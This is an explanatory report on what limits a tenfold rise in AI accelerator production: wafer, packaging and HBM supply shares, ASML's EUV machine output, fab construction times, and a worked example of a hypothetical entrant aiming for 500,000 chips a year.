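# Raising AI accelerator production tenfold: manufacturing and supply barriers for new entrants

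## What a tenfold increase means and how an AI accelerator is made

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic in AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. It performs thousands of these operations at a time. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Developers install accelerators by the thousand in data centres, both to train models and to run them for users. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million by late 2025, and Nvidia accounted for roughly half.

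Most of these designers own no chip factory. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia describes its strategy as "fabless", meaning that it designs the chips and pays other companies to make the silicon, supply the memory, and assemble and test the product. To make ten times as many accelerators, such a company needs its chain of suppliers to make ten times as much for it.

### One accelerator, from design to server

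Nvidia's Blackwell, which went into full production in late 2024, is a useful example because Nvidia has described in some detail how it is made, and most rival accelerators go through much the same steps.

Engineers first produce a design, a set of files that fix the position of every transistor and wire. They then send the files to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out. The manufacturer turns them into photomasks, plates that carry the pattern of each layer of the chip, and runs a small first batch. If those chips have serious faults, the designer changes the masks and waits for another batch. Many designers bring in a specialist for this work. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip components, Google has long relied on the American chip company Broadcom for the TPU, while Amazon's chip group, Annapurna Labs, gets help from Marvell and Alchip.

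A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. The largest, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. It starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 millimetres (12 inches) across. In a factory called a fab, the wafer goes through hundreds of steps over several months. Machines lay down thin films, project the mask patterns onto them with ultraviolet light and etch away the unwanted material, layer by layer, until the transistors and their wiring are complete. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest layers. Each generation of this process is called a node and has a name such as 5nm or 3nm. The number is no longer the size of any particular part of the transistor, but a lower number means that more transistors fit into the same area. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use the 5nm or 3nm families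 for their leading accelerators (chips sold as "4nm" belong to the 5nm family).

The fab produces a wafer covered with identical rectangular circuits called dies. Machines test the dies, saw the wafer apart and set aside the dies that fail, which Epoch AI estimates takes one to four weeks. One wafer gives a few dozen usable accelerator dies, and the cost of each depends largely on the yield, the share of dies that work. A lithography machine can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, an area known as the reticle limit, so Nvidia builds each Blackwell from two large dies side by side.

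The memory comes from other factories. A modern accelerator can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, narrows that gap. Its manufacturer stacks several dies of DRAM, the type of memory found in any computer, and the stack sits right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Epoch AI calls it the most expensive component of an AI chip. The trade publication I-Connect007 reports that one Blackwell needs eight stacks.

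Packaging combines processor dies, memory and the wiring between them into a single finished component, called a package, that a factory can mount on a circuit board. The usual method for accelerators is TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The dies and HBM stacks go onto an interposer, a layer with very fine wiring that carries signals between them. The interposer then goes onto a substrate, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* describes as the part holding the connections to the circuit board. According to the film Nvidia showed at its May 2025 keynote, transcribed in *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025), TSMC and two packaging contractors, SPIL and Amkor, attach 32 Blackwell dies and 128 HBM stacks to each interposer wafer, enough for 16 packages with two dies and eight stacks each.

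A shortage of one part also leaves the others unused. If 32 dies arrive with only 64 stacks of memory, the line can finish eight packages, with 16 good dies left over. A packaging failure also wastes good parts, since the processor dies and the memory in a failed package are scrapped together. TSMC now makes Blackwell wafers in Arizona, but every die from them still crosses the Pacific for packaging, and no company makes HBM in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*.

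KYEC, a Taiwanese testing company, then does the final test, running each Blackwell in an oven at 125 degrees Celsius for several hours so that weak parts fail before they reach a customer's data centre. According to Epoch AI, packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks in total. Including the earlier wafer testing and cutting, it takes about nine to twelve weeks to turn a finished wafer into a finished accelerator.

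The accelerator must then be built into a server before it can be used. At Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, robots place more than 10,000 components on each Blackwell board. Other factories add cooling blocks, network cards and cables, and Foxconn, Wistron, Quanta, Dell and others assemble everything into racks. One Blackwell rack holds 72 GPUs and about 1.2 million components, and weighs 1,800 kilograms. This stage has more participants than any other. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) distinguish server makers that sell under their own brand, such as Dell, from those that build to order for others, such as Quanta, and find the work spread over Asia, the United States and countries such as Mexico. In its March 2026 keynote, Nvidia (2026) said that removing the cables from Vera Rubin, the system that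 follows Blackwell, had cut installation from two days to two hours. That is the company's own figure, but it suggests that better design can speed up rack assembly more easily than the earlier steps, where progress depends on new factories and machines.

### Ten times what?

"Tenfold" can refer to one entrant's output, the whole industry's output, or the computing power that the industry ships. An entrant here is a company that has not yet sold or deployed its own accelerators in large volume, or has only recently begun to.

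For a single entrant, a tenfold increase is a large change from a small base. Cerebras, a Californian company whose processor takes up most of a wafer, said with its second-quarter results in August 2026 that its manufacturing capacity would rise more than tenfold within the year, through new lines at the contract manufacturers Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS (Cerebras, 2026). The figure refers to the most that the lines could assemble. The wafers come separately from TSMC, and the company said it had secured what it needed. Its sales had grown more slowly. The *Prospectus Summary* for its share offering reports that revenue rose from $24.6 million in 2022 to $290.3 million in 2024, nearly twelvefold in two years, and then by 76% to $510 million in 2025.

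A tenfold increase from a small base need not strain suppliers. An entrant that grows from 10,000 accelerators a year to 100,000 needs 90,000 more. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so the extra units equal about a ninth of that quarter's shipments. The capacity to make them already exists, but the entrant has to get a place in the queue, and another customer may get less as a result.

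Raising the whole industry's output tenfold is different, because companies cannot achieve that by taking share from one another. TSMC's packaging lines, the three memory makers and the companies that supply their machines would all have to expand, and production, in Epoch AI's phrase, "scales only as fast as the slowest link". Accelerators could take over some of the leading-edge wafers, most of which still go to phones and other products. There is hardly any HBM to divert in this way, since four American designers already bought about 90% of the world's output in 2025. What follows is mainly about what an entrant can do with its own production, and it covers the industry's total to show where that growth reaches its limits.

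Computing power can rise tenfold with far fewer than ten times the chips. Analysts usually count it in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. One TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. In one quarter of 2026, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% while their combined computing power doubled, because the mix shifted to more powerful models.

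Computing power grows much faster than the number of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of the largest AI systems had grown about 2.5 times a year, with 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times as much performance per chip. At those rates, a tenfold increase in computing power takes about two and a half years. A tenfold increase in chips takes almost five, by which time computing power has risen roughly a hundredfold. Those figures cover only the largest systems, but growth in worldwide sales seems to divide similarly between chip numbers and performance. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and performance per chip has risen about 1.6 times a year over the longer run.

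A count of accelerators doesn't reflect how much material each one contains. The H100 has one processor die and 80 gigabytes of HBM, while the B300, a late Blackwell model, has two dies and 288 gigabytes. Making ten times as many B300s as H100s would therefore take 36 times as much HBM. Counting in H100-equivalents leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is answering users. By an Epoch AI index that includes them, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power alone grew 2.6 times.

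### The entrants

Start-ups such as Cerebras and the younger Etched design a chip, buy wafers from TSMC and sell the resulting hardware, or access to it. This spares them the cost of building a fab, which Carpinelli and colleagues put at tens of billions of dollars, and the years of practice needed to run one well. But they must compete for supply with Nvidia, which can secure it with non-cancellable orders and deposits. Some try to avoid the worst shortages. Cerebras, for example, uses no HBM, CoWoS or 3nm wafers, all of which it describes as in short supply.

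Cloud companies that design chips for their own data centres start from a stronger position than other entrants, because they are their own first customer and can commit to large orders before anyone else has tested the product. Google and Amazon have done this for so long that they are no longer really entrants. Google ships more accelerators than anyone except Nvidia and now sells TPU systems to outsiders, including at least a million chips for the AI developer Anthropic, according to SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7*. Among the newer entrants, Meta and Microsoft have their own chips but make far fewer of them, and Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first chips, as CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported in September 2026.

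Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, builds its Ascend accelerators through a separate manufacturing chain because it has to do without the leading suppliers. American export controls restrict its access to TSMC, and the United States and its allies also control sales of HBM and the most advanced lithography machines to China. Ascend accelerators made up about 6% of the AI chips shipped in 2025. While a start-up short of packaging can wait or pay more, Huawei needs domestic suppliers that are able to do the work.

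### What catching up could mean

The simplest measure is volume, either the number of accelerators a company ships or their combined computing power. By that measure, an entrant has to grow faster than a leader that is itself growing quickly.

Cost per unit of computing is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If that continued, an entrant that took two years to bring a chip matching today's average to volume production would offer less than half the performance per dollar that was typical by then. The improvement comes in jumps, however, so the timing of an entrant's launch matters a good deal. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell.

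Those figures are based on prices, and Nvidia charges well above what its chips cost to make. The H100 launched at $34,000 in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the H200, which has the same processor and more memory, costs about $3,480 to manufacture, excluding research and software. This gap is probably the best opening for new entrants. A cloud company that makes its own accelerators only has to beat Nvidia's price, which it can do even if its chip is somewhat worse and costs more to produce.

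The third sense of catching up is by chip generation, which means having a product on the same node, with memory of the same standard and similar performance, at about the same time as the leader. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, says that Google's TPU 8i, which went into production in 2026, matches or beats Nvidia's Rubin. Broadcom sells the chip, so the claim needs a neutral test, but Tan would be unlikely to make it about a product two generations behind.

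A company can succeed on one of these measures and fail on the others. A start-up might build an excellent chip on the newest node but ship only a few thousand. Huawei could ship many older-generation accelerators at a high cost per unit of computing and still find buyers, because the two governments' rules have, according to Nvidia, effectively shut Nvidia out of China's data-centre market.

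## Which input limits output

An accelerator company's output is limited by whichever of its wafers, packaging capacity or memory supports the fewest units. If memory runs short, for example, good dies go unused.

### The smallest-input rule

For an accelerator that uses logic wafers (the wafers that carry processor dies), CoWoS packaging and HBM, the rule is:

A = Q × min(W × D × Y ÷ n, C × P, H ÷ s)

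A is the number of working accelerators a month, and "min" means the smallest of the three quantities in the brackets. They are:

- **Logic wafers:** W wafers a month, each with room for D dies, of which a share Y work. Each accelerator needs n dies.
- **Packaging:** C CoWoS wafers a month, each holding P packages.
- **Memory:** H stacks of HBM a month, with s stacks in each accelerator.

Q is the packaging yield, the share of packages that work. It multiplies the whole result because each failed package also wastes the dies and memory inside it.

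Suppose a company has secured 2,000 logic wafers, 3,000 CoWoS wafers and 250,000 HBM stacks a month for an accelerator with two dies and eight stacks. If each logic wafer has room for 62 dies and 60% of them work, the company has enough dies for 37,200 accelerators. At 15 packages per CoWoS wafer, it has enough packaging for 45,000. The HBM is enough for only 31,250, so with a packaging yield of 98% the company finishes about 30,600. Because HBM is the limit, another 1,000 logic wafers would not raise output. The company could make more accelerators with another 50,000 stacks, but it would run out of dies before using all the HBM.

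Other parts fit into the rule the same way. If every accelerator needs a substrate, the supply of substrates is a fourth quantity inside the brackets, and it could be the smallest.

### What four designers used in 2025

Neither TSMC nor its customers publish how many wafers go into accelerators. Epoch AI estimated the figures for 2025 from accelerator sales by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It divided each company's revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold. For Nvidia and AMD, it added unfinished and unsold chips, which had also used up parts. It then multiplied the number of chips by what each type contains, allowing for yields, and divided the result by world supply.

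Epoch AI also estimated supply. For logic, it divided TSMC's revenue from its 3nm and 5nm families by the price of a wafer and scaled the result up to include other foundries, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For CoWoS, it used industry analysts' figures for TSMC's capacity, which came to about 600,000 wafers over the period. It measured HBM in dollars, starting from the memory maker Micron's estimate of a $35 billion market.

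Parts go into an accelerator weeks before it is sold, so the estimate also has to allow for time lags. Epoch AI first assumed that fabs make the logic dies about 16 weeks before shipment and that packaging, which needs the HBM to be on hand, happens about eight weeks before. It later cut the logic lag to ten weeks, counting from the finished wafer. The lags matter because supply was growing fast, with TSMC's CoWoS capacity rising from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 during 2025. Comparing chips sold in December with December's capacity, instead of October's, would understate how much of the packaging capacity was in use.

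Many of the inputs, such as yields and memory prices, are uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each one a range and a most likely value. It then used Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer picks a random value from every range and calculates the shares, repeating this 10,000 times in the current version. Epoch AI reports the median and the interval that contains 90% of the results.

It found that the four designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. The revised figures are about 87%, 90% and 10%, respectively. Epoch AI thinks that Apple alone probably used more 3nm wafers than all four accelerator designers together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) concludes that a designer that wanted more logic wafers could outbid phone chip makers, while one that wanted more packaging or memory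 mostly had to wait for suppliers to build new capacity.

A high share doesn't prove a shortage, because suppliers make HBM almost entirely for AI chips and AI companies would buy most of it even in a glut. The better evidence is that the memory makers had sold out and that the shares changed over time in line with industry reports. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then dropped to around 85% as TSMC added lines. Their share of HBM rose from roughly two-thirds in 2024 to 97% by the end of 2025, partly because each new chip carried more memory and partly because American export controls had shut out Chinese buyers.

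The estimates are also uncertain because Epoch AI infers chip numbers from revenue, and die sizes and yields from public specifications and analysts' reports. It doesn't count parts that Google and Amazon held in stock, which probably makes their shares too low, and it leaves out Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and several start-ups. The interval comes from randomly varying only some of the numbers, so it leaves out other errors, such as a wrong assumption about how companies record their stock. Epoch AI estimates that Google used 81,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while the bank JP Morgan estimates 96,000 for Google's partner Broadcom, possibly because it includes chips for other customers. Errors of that size matter for any single company, but they are far too small to explain the difference between 10% of one input and 90% of another.

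### How the shortage spread in 2026

Logic wafers were the next input to run short. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) attributes this to accelerator designers moving from 4nm to 3nm between late 2025 and 2026, before most makers of phone and PC processors had moved on to 2nm, so both groups wanted 3nm wafers at once. Samsung and Intel lagged behind TSMC at that node, and few companies could have switched foundry quickly anyway because most fix their designs one to three years ahead.

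By June 2026 TSMC had raised its 3nm capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month and still could not meet demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that logic makes up about 13% of what the four designers spend on components, against 63% for HBM, so the expected 15% price increase would add only about 2% to the total. That helps explain how AI companies can outbid other customers. But they can do so only while other customers still have wafers to give up, and the move to 3nm concentrated AI companies' demand on one part of TSMC's output.

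The older shortages continued. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that all three were in short supply, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (Zheng, 2026) reported that customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded, and that Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

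Cheaper parts also ran short, and a part that accounts for a tiny fraction of an accelerator's cost can still hold up the whole product. TrendForce found shortages of substrates and of T-glass, a glass-fibre cloth that keeps substrates from warping. In November 2026 Nvidia announced agreements for additional capacity with two substrate makers, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics. Broadcom has named optical components and circuit boards as limits, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*. Epoch AI tracks supply only for logic, CoWoS and HBM, so its method would miss shortages of these cheaper parts.

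Ordinary memory also became scarce, which affected phones more directly than accelerators. Memory makers produce HBM and ordinary DRAM in the same factories, so more of one tends to mean less of the other. Early in 2026, when analysts widely expected the memory shortage to hurt smartphone sales, the investment bank Macquarie forecast an 11.6% fall in sales that year, according to a report carried by Longport. In July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that rising component prices were hurting consumer products. TSMC's smartphone revenue fell 4% that quarter, while its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes accelerators, rose 20%. If phone makers need fewer processors, some leading-edge wafers may become available for accelerators, so the memory shortage could slightly ease the wafer shortage.

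### An entrant that wants 500,000 accelerators

A hypothetical entrant makes 50,000 accelerators a year and wants to make 500,000. Its accelerator resembles Blackwell, with two dies close to the reticle limit and eight stacks of HBM.

The entrant would need about 2% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity if TSMC can handle 130,000 wafers a month. This assumes 15 packages per wafer, one fewer than in Nvidia's film about Blackwell, and a packaging yield of 98%. The entrant must then start about 510,000 packages a year, which takes about 34,000 wafers, or 2,800 a month. Epoch AI uses a lower capacity figure of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, which would raise the entrant's share to about 3%.

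This estimate assumes logic dies of 800 square millimetres. About 62 fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, excluding a 3-millimetre rim. In its cost estimate for Nvidia's Blackwell B200, which has two dies of that size, Epoch AI puts the die yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%. At 60%, each wafer gives about 37 good dies, so the entrant needs 27,000 wafers a year, or 2,300 a month. That is about 1.4% of TSMC's 3nm capacity in mid-2026.

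The entrant would need 4.1 million stacks of HBM a year. Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars, and its cost estimate uses about $15 per gigabyte. At that price, the stacks would cost about $1.5 billion a year at 24 gigabytes each, as in the B200, or $2.2 billion at 36 gigabytes each, as in the B300. World HBM sales were running at about $45 billion a year at the end of 2025, so the entrant would need between 3% and 5% of them. Its share of the 2026 market should be lower because that market is bigger.

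| Input | For 50,000 a year | For 500,000 a year | Share of supply at 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers a month | 280 | 2,800 | 2–3% |
| Logic wafers a month | 230 | 2,300 | about 1.4% |
| HBM stacks a month | 34,000 | 340,000 | 3–5% |

The packaging yield is the most optimistic of these assumptions. Epoch AI puts the yield at 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S, the mature version of the process. Blackwell uses the newer CoWoS-L, for which the B200 cost estimate uses a range of 65% to 95%. At 65%, the entrant would need 50% more of all three inputs, including 4,300 CoWoS wafers a month. A die yield of 40% would raise the logic requirement to 3,400 wafers a month but leave the other two unchanged. Even with the worst of these yields, the entrant's share of each input stays below 10%.

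### The same increase for Nvidia

In 2025 Nvidia used about 7% of the world's advanced logic wafers, 59% of CoWoS capacity and 69% of HBM, according to Epoch AI. Making ten times as many of the same chips would take roughly three-quarters of that year's advanced logic wafers, nearly six times its CoWoS capacity and seven times its HBM. Nvidia would need about 314,000 CoWoS wafers a month from TSMC, more than twice the 130,000 assumed above, and over 200,000 logic wafers a month, more than TSMC's entire 3nm capacity in mid-2026. Nvidia's suppliers would have to build most of that capacity. In November 2026 Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue had already risen by 110% in a year.

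The entrant's extra 450,000 accelerators, by contrast, would take about 2,550 CoWoS wafers a month, roughly the monthly capacity TSMC added every five weeks during 2025. But other companies have already reserved most of the supply. In 2025 the four largest designers left about 13% of CoWoS capacity, or some 83,000 wafers, and about $3.5 billion of HBM. The entrant would need 40% of those wafers and between 40% and 60% of that memory, and would compete for both with every other small designer. The remainder is the least certain part of Epoch AI's estimate, since it includes idle capacity and any errors in the other figures.

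A small entrant's place in the queue for supplies seems to limit it more than the industry's total capacity does. Google is a far larger customer than any start-up, yet TrendForce reports that it ran short of materials in 2026 because it secured key components late, while Nvidia had reserved its own supply early. By November 2026 Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). The order of the queue can change, though. Chen reports that Amazon's chip group obtained more of TSMC's 3nm capacity in 2026 after sending TSMC more designs to manufacture.

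## Leading-edge wafers: fabs, machines and waiting times

Amazon's chip group moved up TSMC's queue in 2026, but no customer could get TSMC to make many more wafers at short notice. To make more wafers, a foundry can build a new fab, put more machines into an existing one, or get more out of the machines it has. Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years and a major upgrade about two. It counts from when investors credibly commit to somewhere between the first chips and full production, so either figure could be off by several months.

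### From empty site to first volume

The foundry needs land with enough power and water, and permits to build on it. In the United States, federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to cause less delay in the current political climate. A company can save time by applying for permits before it has raised the money, or by building next to fabs it already runs.

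Contractors then build the shell on foundations that damp vibration. Inside, they fit the clean room, where filters remove nearly all the dust from the air because a single particle can ruin a die. They also lay pipes for very pure water, gases and chemicals. American fabs built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years to construct, and Epoch AI puts TSMC's Arizona construction at about three years.

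The foundry orders its machines during construction because they take 12 to 18 months to arrive. As a rough industry rule, machines account for 70% to 80% of the cost of a leading-edge fab, so a $20 billion fab might contain $15 billion of equipment.

Engineers assemble each machine on site, connect it to power, gas and vacuum lines, and test it on trial wafers. This is slow because the tolerances are tight. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, says in the company's *Financial performance* that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter when working at nanometre accuracy.

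The next job is process matching. A customer designs its chip around the behaviour of an existing fab's transistors, so if the new fab's transistors behave differently, the customer may have to test the chip again or even change it. Engineers therefore run the same test wafers in both fabs, compare line widths and electrical measurements, and adjust the machines until the results agree. Intel had to do something similar when it introduced a new kind of lithography machine. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel qualified certain layers of its 18A process on both the new machine and the older one, and that the yields match.

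The fab starts customers' wafers in volume only after that, at first with a lower yield than it will reach later. TSMC's second fab in Arizona shows roughly how long these last steps take. TSMC said on its October 2026 earnings call that the building was complete, engineers were moving machines in, and it expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, nine to eleven months later (Zhang, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

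| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Months on an existing site, sometimes years on a new one | Small |
| Shell and clean room | 2.5 to 3 years in the United States | Roughly 20–30% of the total |
| Delivery of machines | 12–18 months from order, overlapping with construction | Roughly 70–80% of the total |
| Installation, matching and first volume | 9–11 months at TSMC's second Arizona fab | Staff, test wafers and machines that earn nothing yet |

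A delay near the end costs much more than one at the start. If a foundry writes off a €240 million machine over five years, each idle day costs it about €130,000. A fab has hundreds of machines, though most are cheaper.

### The machine that only ASML makes

Printing the finest layers requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the best older machines, which use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, so it can print much finer lines in one exposure. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

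ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024. They brought in €11.6 billion, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, an average of about €240 million each. Four were High-NA machines, a newer type whose optics collect light over a wider range of angles and print finer detail. TSMC does not plan to start using High-NA until 2030, so until then its output depends on the standard "low-NA" type.

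ASML (2026) said in July that it had capacity for around 65 low-NA machines in 2026. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028.

| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | Sold |
| 2025 | 44 | Sold |
| 2026 | about 65 | Capacity |
| 2027 | about 85 | Planned capacity |
| 2028 | about 110 | Under study in July 2026 |

Coverage of ASML often contains larger numbers, such as the 86 new lithography machines it sold in the second quarter of 2026 or the 535 systems in its *2025 Annual Report*, which are a full year's sales. Both figures count every type of machine, and most of the 86 were DUV.

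Even with this expansion, ASML's planned supply for 2027 and 2028 will not fully meet demand, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October. Some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML is looking for ways to go beyond the second 30% increase. It began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026, but this is unlikely to help much before 2028. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, notes that customers interested in future orders may not buy, and that their forecasts can change before the machines are ready. ASML has reason to be cautious because it must pay for the expansion first.

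ASML also depends on 5,100 suppliers of its own. In its annual report, quoted by longform.social, ASML warns that it could not carry on its business if Carl Zeiss SMT, the only maker of its optics, failed to maintain or expand production. Parts shortages affect other equipment too. In June 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei said that machines for making advanced chips were in short supply and that the toolmakers blamed a lack of components (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

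Processor fabs won't get all the extra EUV machines, because memory makers will use some of them to print DRAM for HBM. ASML expects its 2026 system sales to rise by more than 75% for memory and more than 25% for advanced logic, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary of the company's July call.

Counting new machines understates the growth in capacity, because ASML also upgrades machines its customers already own. In 2025 it upgraded many older EUV machines to the faster NXE:3800E standard, and in the third quarter of 2026 servicing and upgrades brought in €3.29 billion. An upgrade avoids the wait for a new building, but it raises a fab's output only if the other machines can keep up.

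If ASML could keep raising annual shipments by 30% a year, they would take almost nine years to rise tenfold. But fabs keep their machines for many years, so the number in use grows even when shipments don't. Under the July plans, ASML would deliver about 260 low-NA machines from 2026 to 2028, three times as many as in the two years before.

### Months inside the fab

Once the machines are running, each wafer still takes months to process. Fab engineers often estimate this cycle time from the number of mask layers, allowing roughly one to one and a half days per layer. At that rate, a leading-edge chip with 80 layers would take 80 to 120 days.

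The machines work on a wafer for only part of that time. The wafer spends much of the rest in queues, which get longer as the fab gets busier. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait at a machine is u ÷ (1 − u) times the processing time, where u is the share of time the machine is busy. At 80% the wait is four times the processing time, and at 90% it is nine times. Real fabs have shorter waits because they schedule their wafers, but the waits still grow as machines get busier. A foundry that fills every machine during a shortage produces more wafers a month, but each one takes longer to finish. It can move an urgent batch to the front of every queue, but other customers' wafers then wait longer.

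EUV machines shorten wafer production by reducing the number of steps. A very fine layer may need several exposures on an older machine, with etching after each, but only one on an EUV machine. Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* reports that memory makers want EUV partly because it cuts these steps, which also frees capacity on other machines.

A chip designer must wait at least one cycle time for a corrected chip. If an entrant finds a fault in the transistors of its first chips, its engineers can fix the design in days, but the foundry must make new masks and run new wafers from the beginning, which takes 11 to 17 weeks. Testing, packaging and assembly take another nine to twelve. The first corrected accelerators arrive five to seven months after the fix, and hiring more engineers doesn't shorten the wait. If those chips reveal another fault that the first had hidden, the wait starts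 again.

Designers often shorten the wait for a corrected chip by having the foundry hold some wafers in reserve once the transistors are complete, before the wiring is added in the layers above. If the fault can be fixed in the wiring alone, the foundry finishes those wafers with new masks for the upper layers, which can save perhaps half the time in the fab.

A long cycle time also makes mistakes during a ramp more expensive. The hypothetical entrant that wants 500,000 accelerators a year needs about 2,300 wafers a month. With a cycle time of 14 weeks, it always has about 7,400 wafers in the fab, enough for roughly 137,000 accelerators at a 60% die yield. If a serious fault shows up only in finished chips, every wafer still in the fab may have it too. The entrant can test the first chips thoroughly before starting volume production, which delays it by several months, or start early and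 risk those wafers. An established designer faces the same choice but can sell its previous model in the meantime.

### TSMC's expansion

TSMC began 2026 planning to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on capital equipment and buildings, and by October its budget was $60 billion to $64 billion. In the spring, techsoda (2026) reported in *TSMC Q1 Earnings* that capital spending had stayed at around 30% of revenue for three years. The ratio was still about 30% in the third quarter, when TSMC spent $13.8 billion and took in $46.7 billion. Its spending has grown fast, but only about as fast as its revenue.

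TSMC pays for a fab years before it knows how many wafers customers will buy, and it still bears much of the cost if they buy fewer than expected. Zhang reports that TSMC checks demand forecasts by talking to its customers' customers and sending staff to see how far American data centres have got with construction and power supply. Beyond 2026, it had promised only that its total capital spending from 2026 to 2028 would be significantly higher than in the previous three years.

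"We are trying not to become the bottleneck," Wei said in June. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3nm.

| 3nm fab | State of the project in October 2026 | Volume production expected |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Built, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
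| Tainan, additional fab | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | On schedule | 2028 |

The additional Tainan fab is due 15 to 20 months after TSMC announced it, far less than Epoch AI's figure of four to five years for a new fab. TSMC may have started preparing before the announcement, and it already has 3nm fabs, engineers and suppliers in the city. An entrant building its own fab would have none of these advantages. Fabs outside Taiwan also cost TSMC more to run. TSMC expects them to lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four in the next few years.

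In the meantime, TSMC is getting more 3nm wafers from its existing fabs by converting 5nm machines in Taiwan to 3nm work and shifting capacity among its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines. This is quicker than building new fabs, but it reduces wafer output at another node. Accelerators made on the 5nm family, such as Blackwell, could lose some capacity to newer models.

The 2nm node should also relieve some of the pressure on 3nm, because phone makers will need fewer 3nm wafers as they move their newest processors to 2nm. The 2nm node entered volume production at the end of 2025 and made up 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue by the third quarter of 2026. TSMC expects the annual capacity of its 2nm family to more than double in 2027. The relief may be brief, because accelerator designers will want 2nm wafers too.

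TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction in October. It planned 13 in Taiwan over the next few years, including packaging plants, and five or six abroad. It was also looking at sites in Texas and talking to Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project, about using its capacity, provided TSMC ran the fab. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that orders were already spilling over to other foundries.

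### Does every tenfold increase take a year longer?

Epoch AI argues from these waiting times that AI companies' computing power will soon grow more slowly. Investors cannot know what a thousandfold increase in computing would earn, so they are likely to pay for a smaller one, perhaps tenfold, and look at the returns before paying for the next. Each increase also takes longer to deliver, because a bigger order uses up spare capacity and suppliers must build more.

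Its estimates run from almost no wait for a company that rents less than $30 million of GPUs to about half a year for one that buys up to $1 billion of them. At $3 billion the company needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years. At about $30 billion chipmakers have to upgrade a fab, which takes two years, and at $300 billion they need new fabs, which take four to five. On average, each tenfold increase in spending between $30 million and $300 billion adds about a year to the wait.

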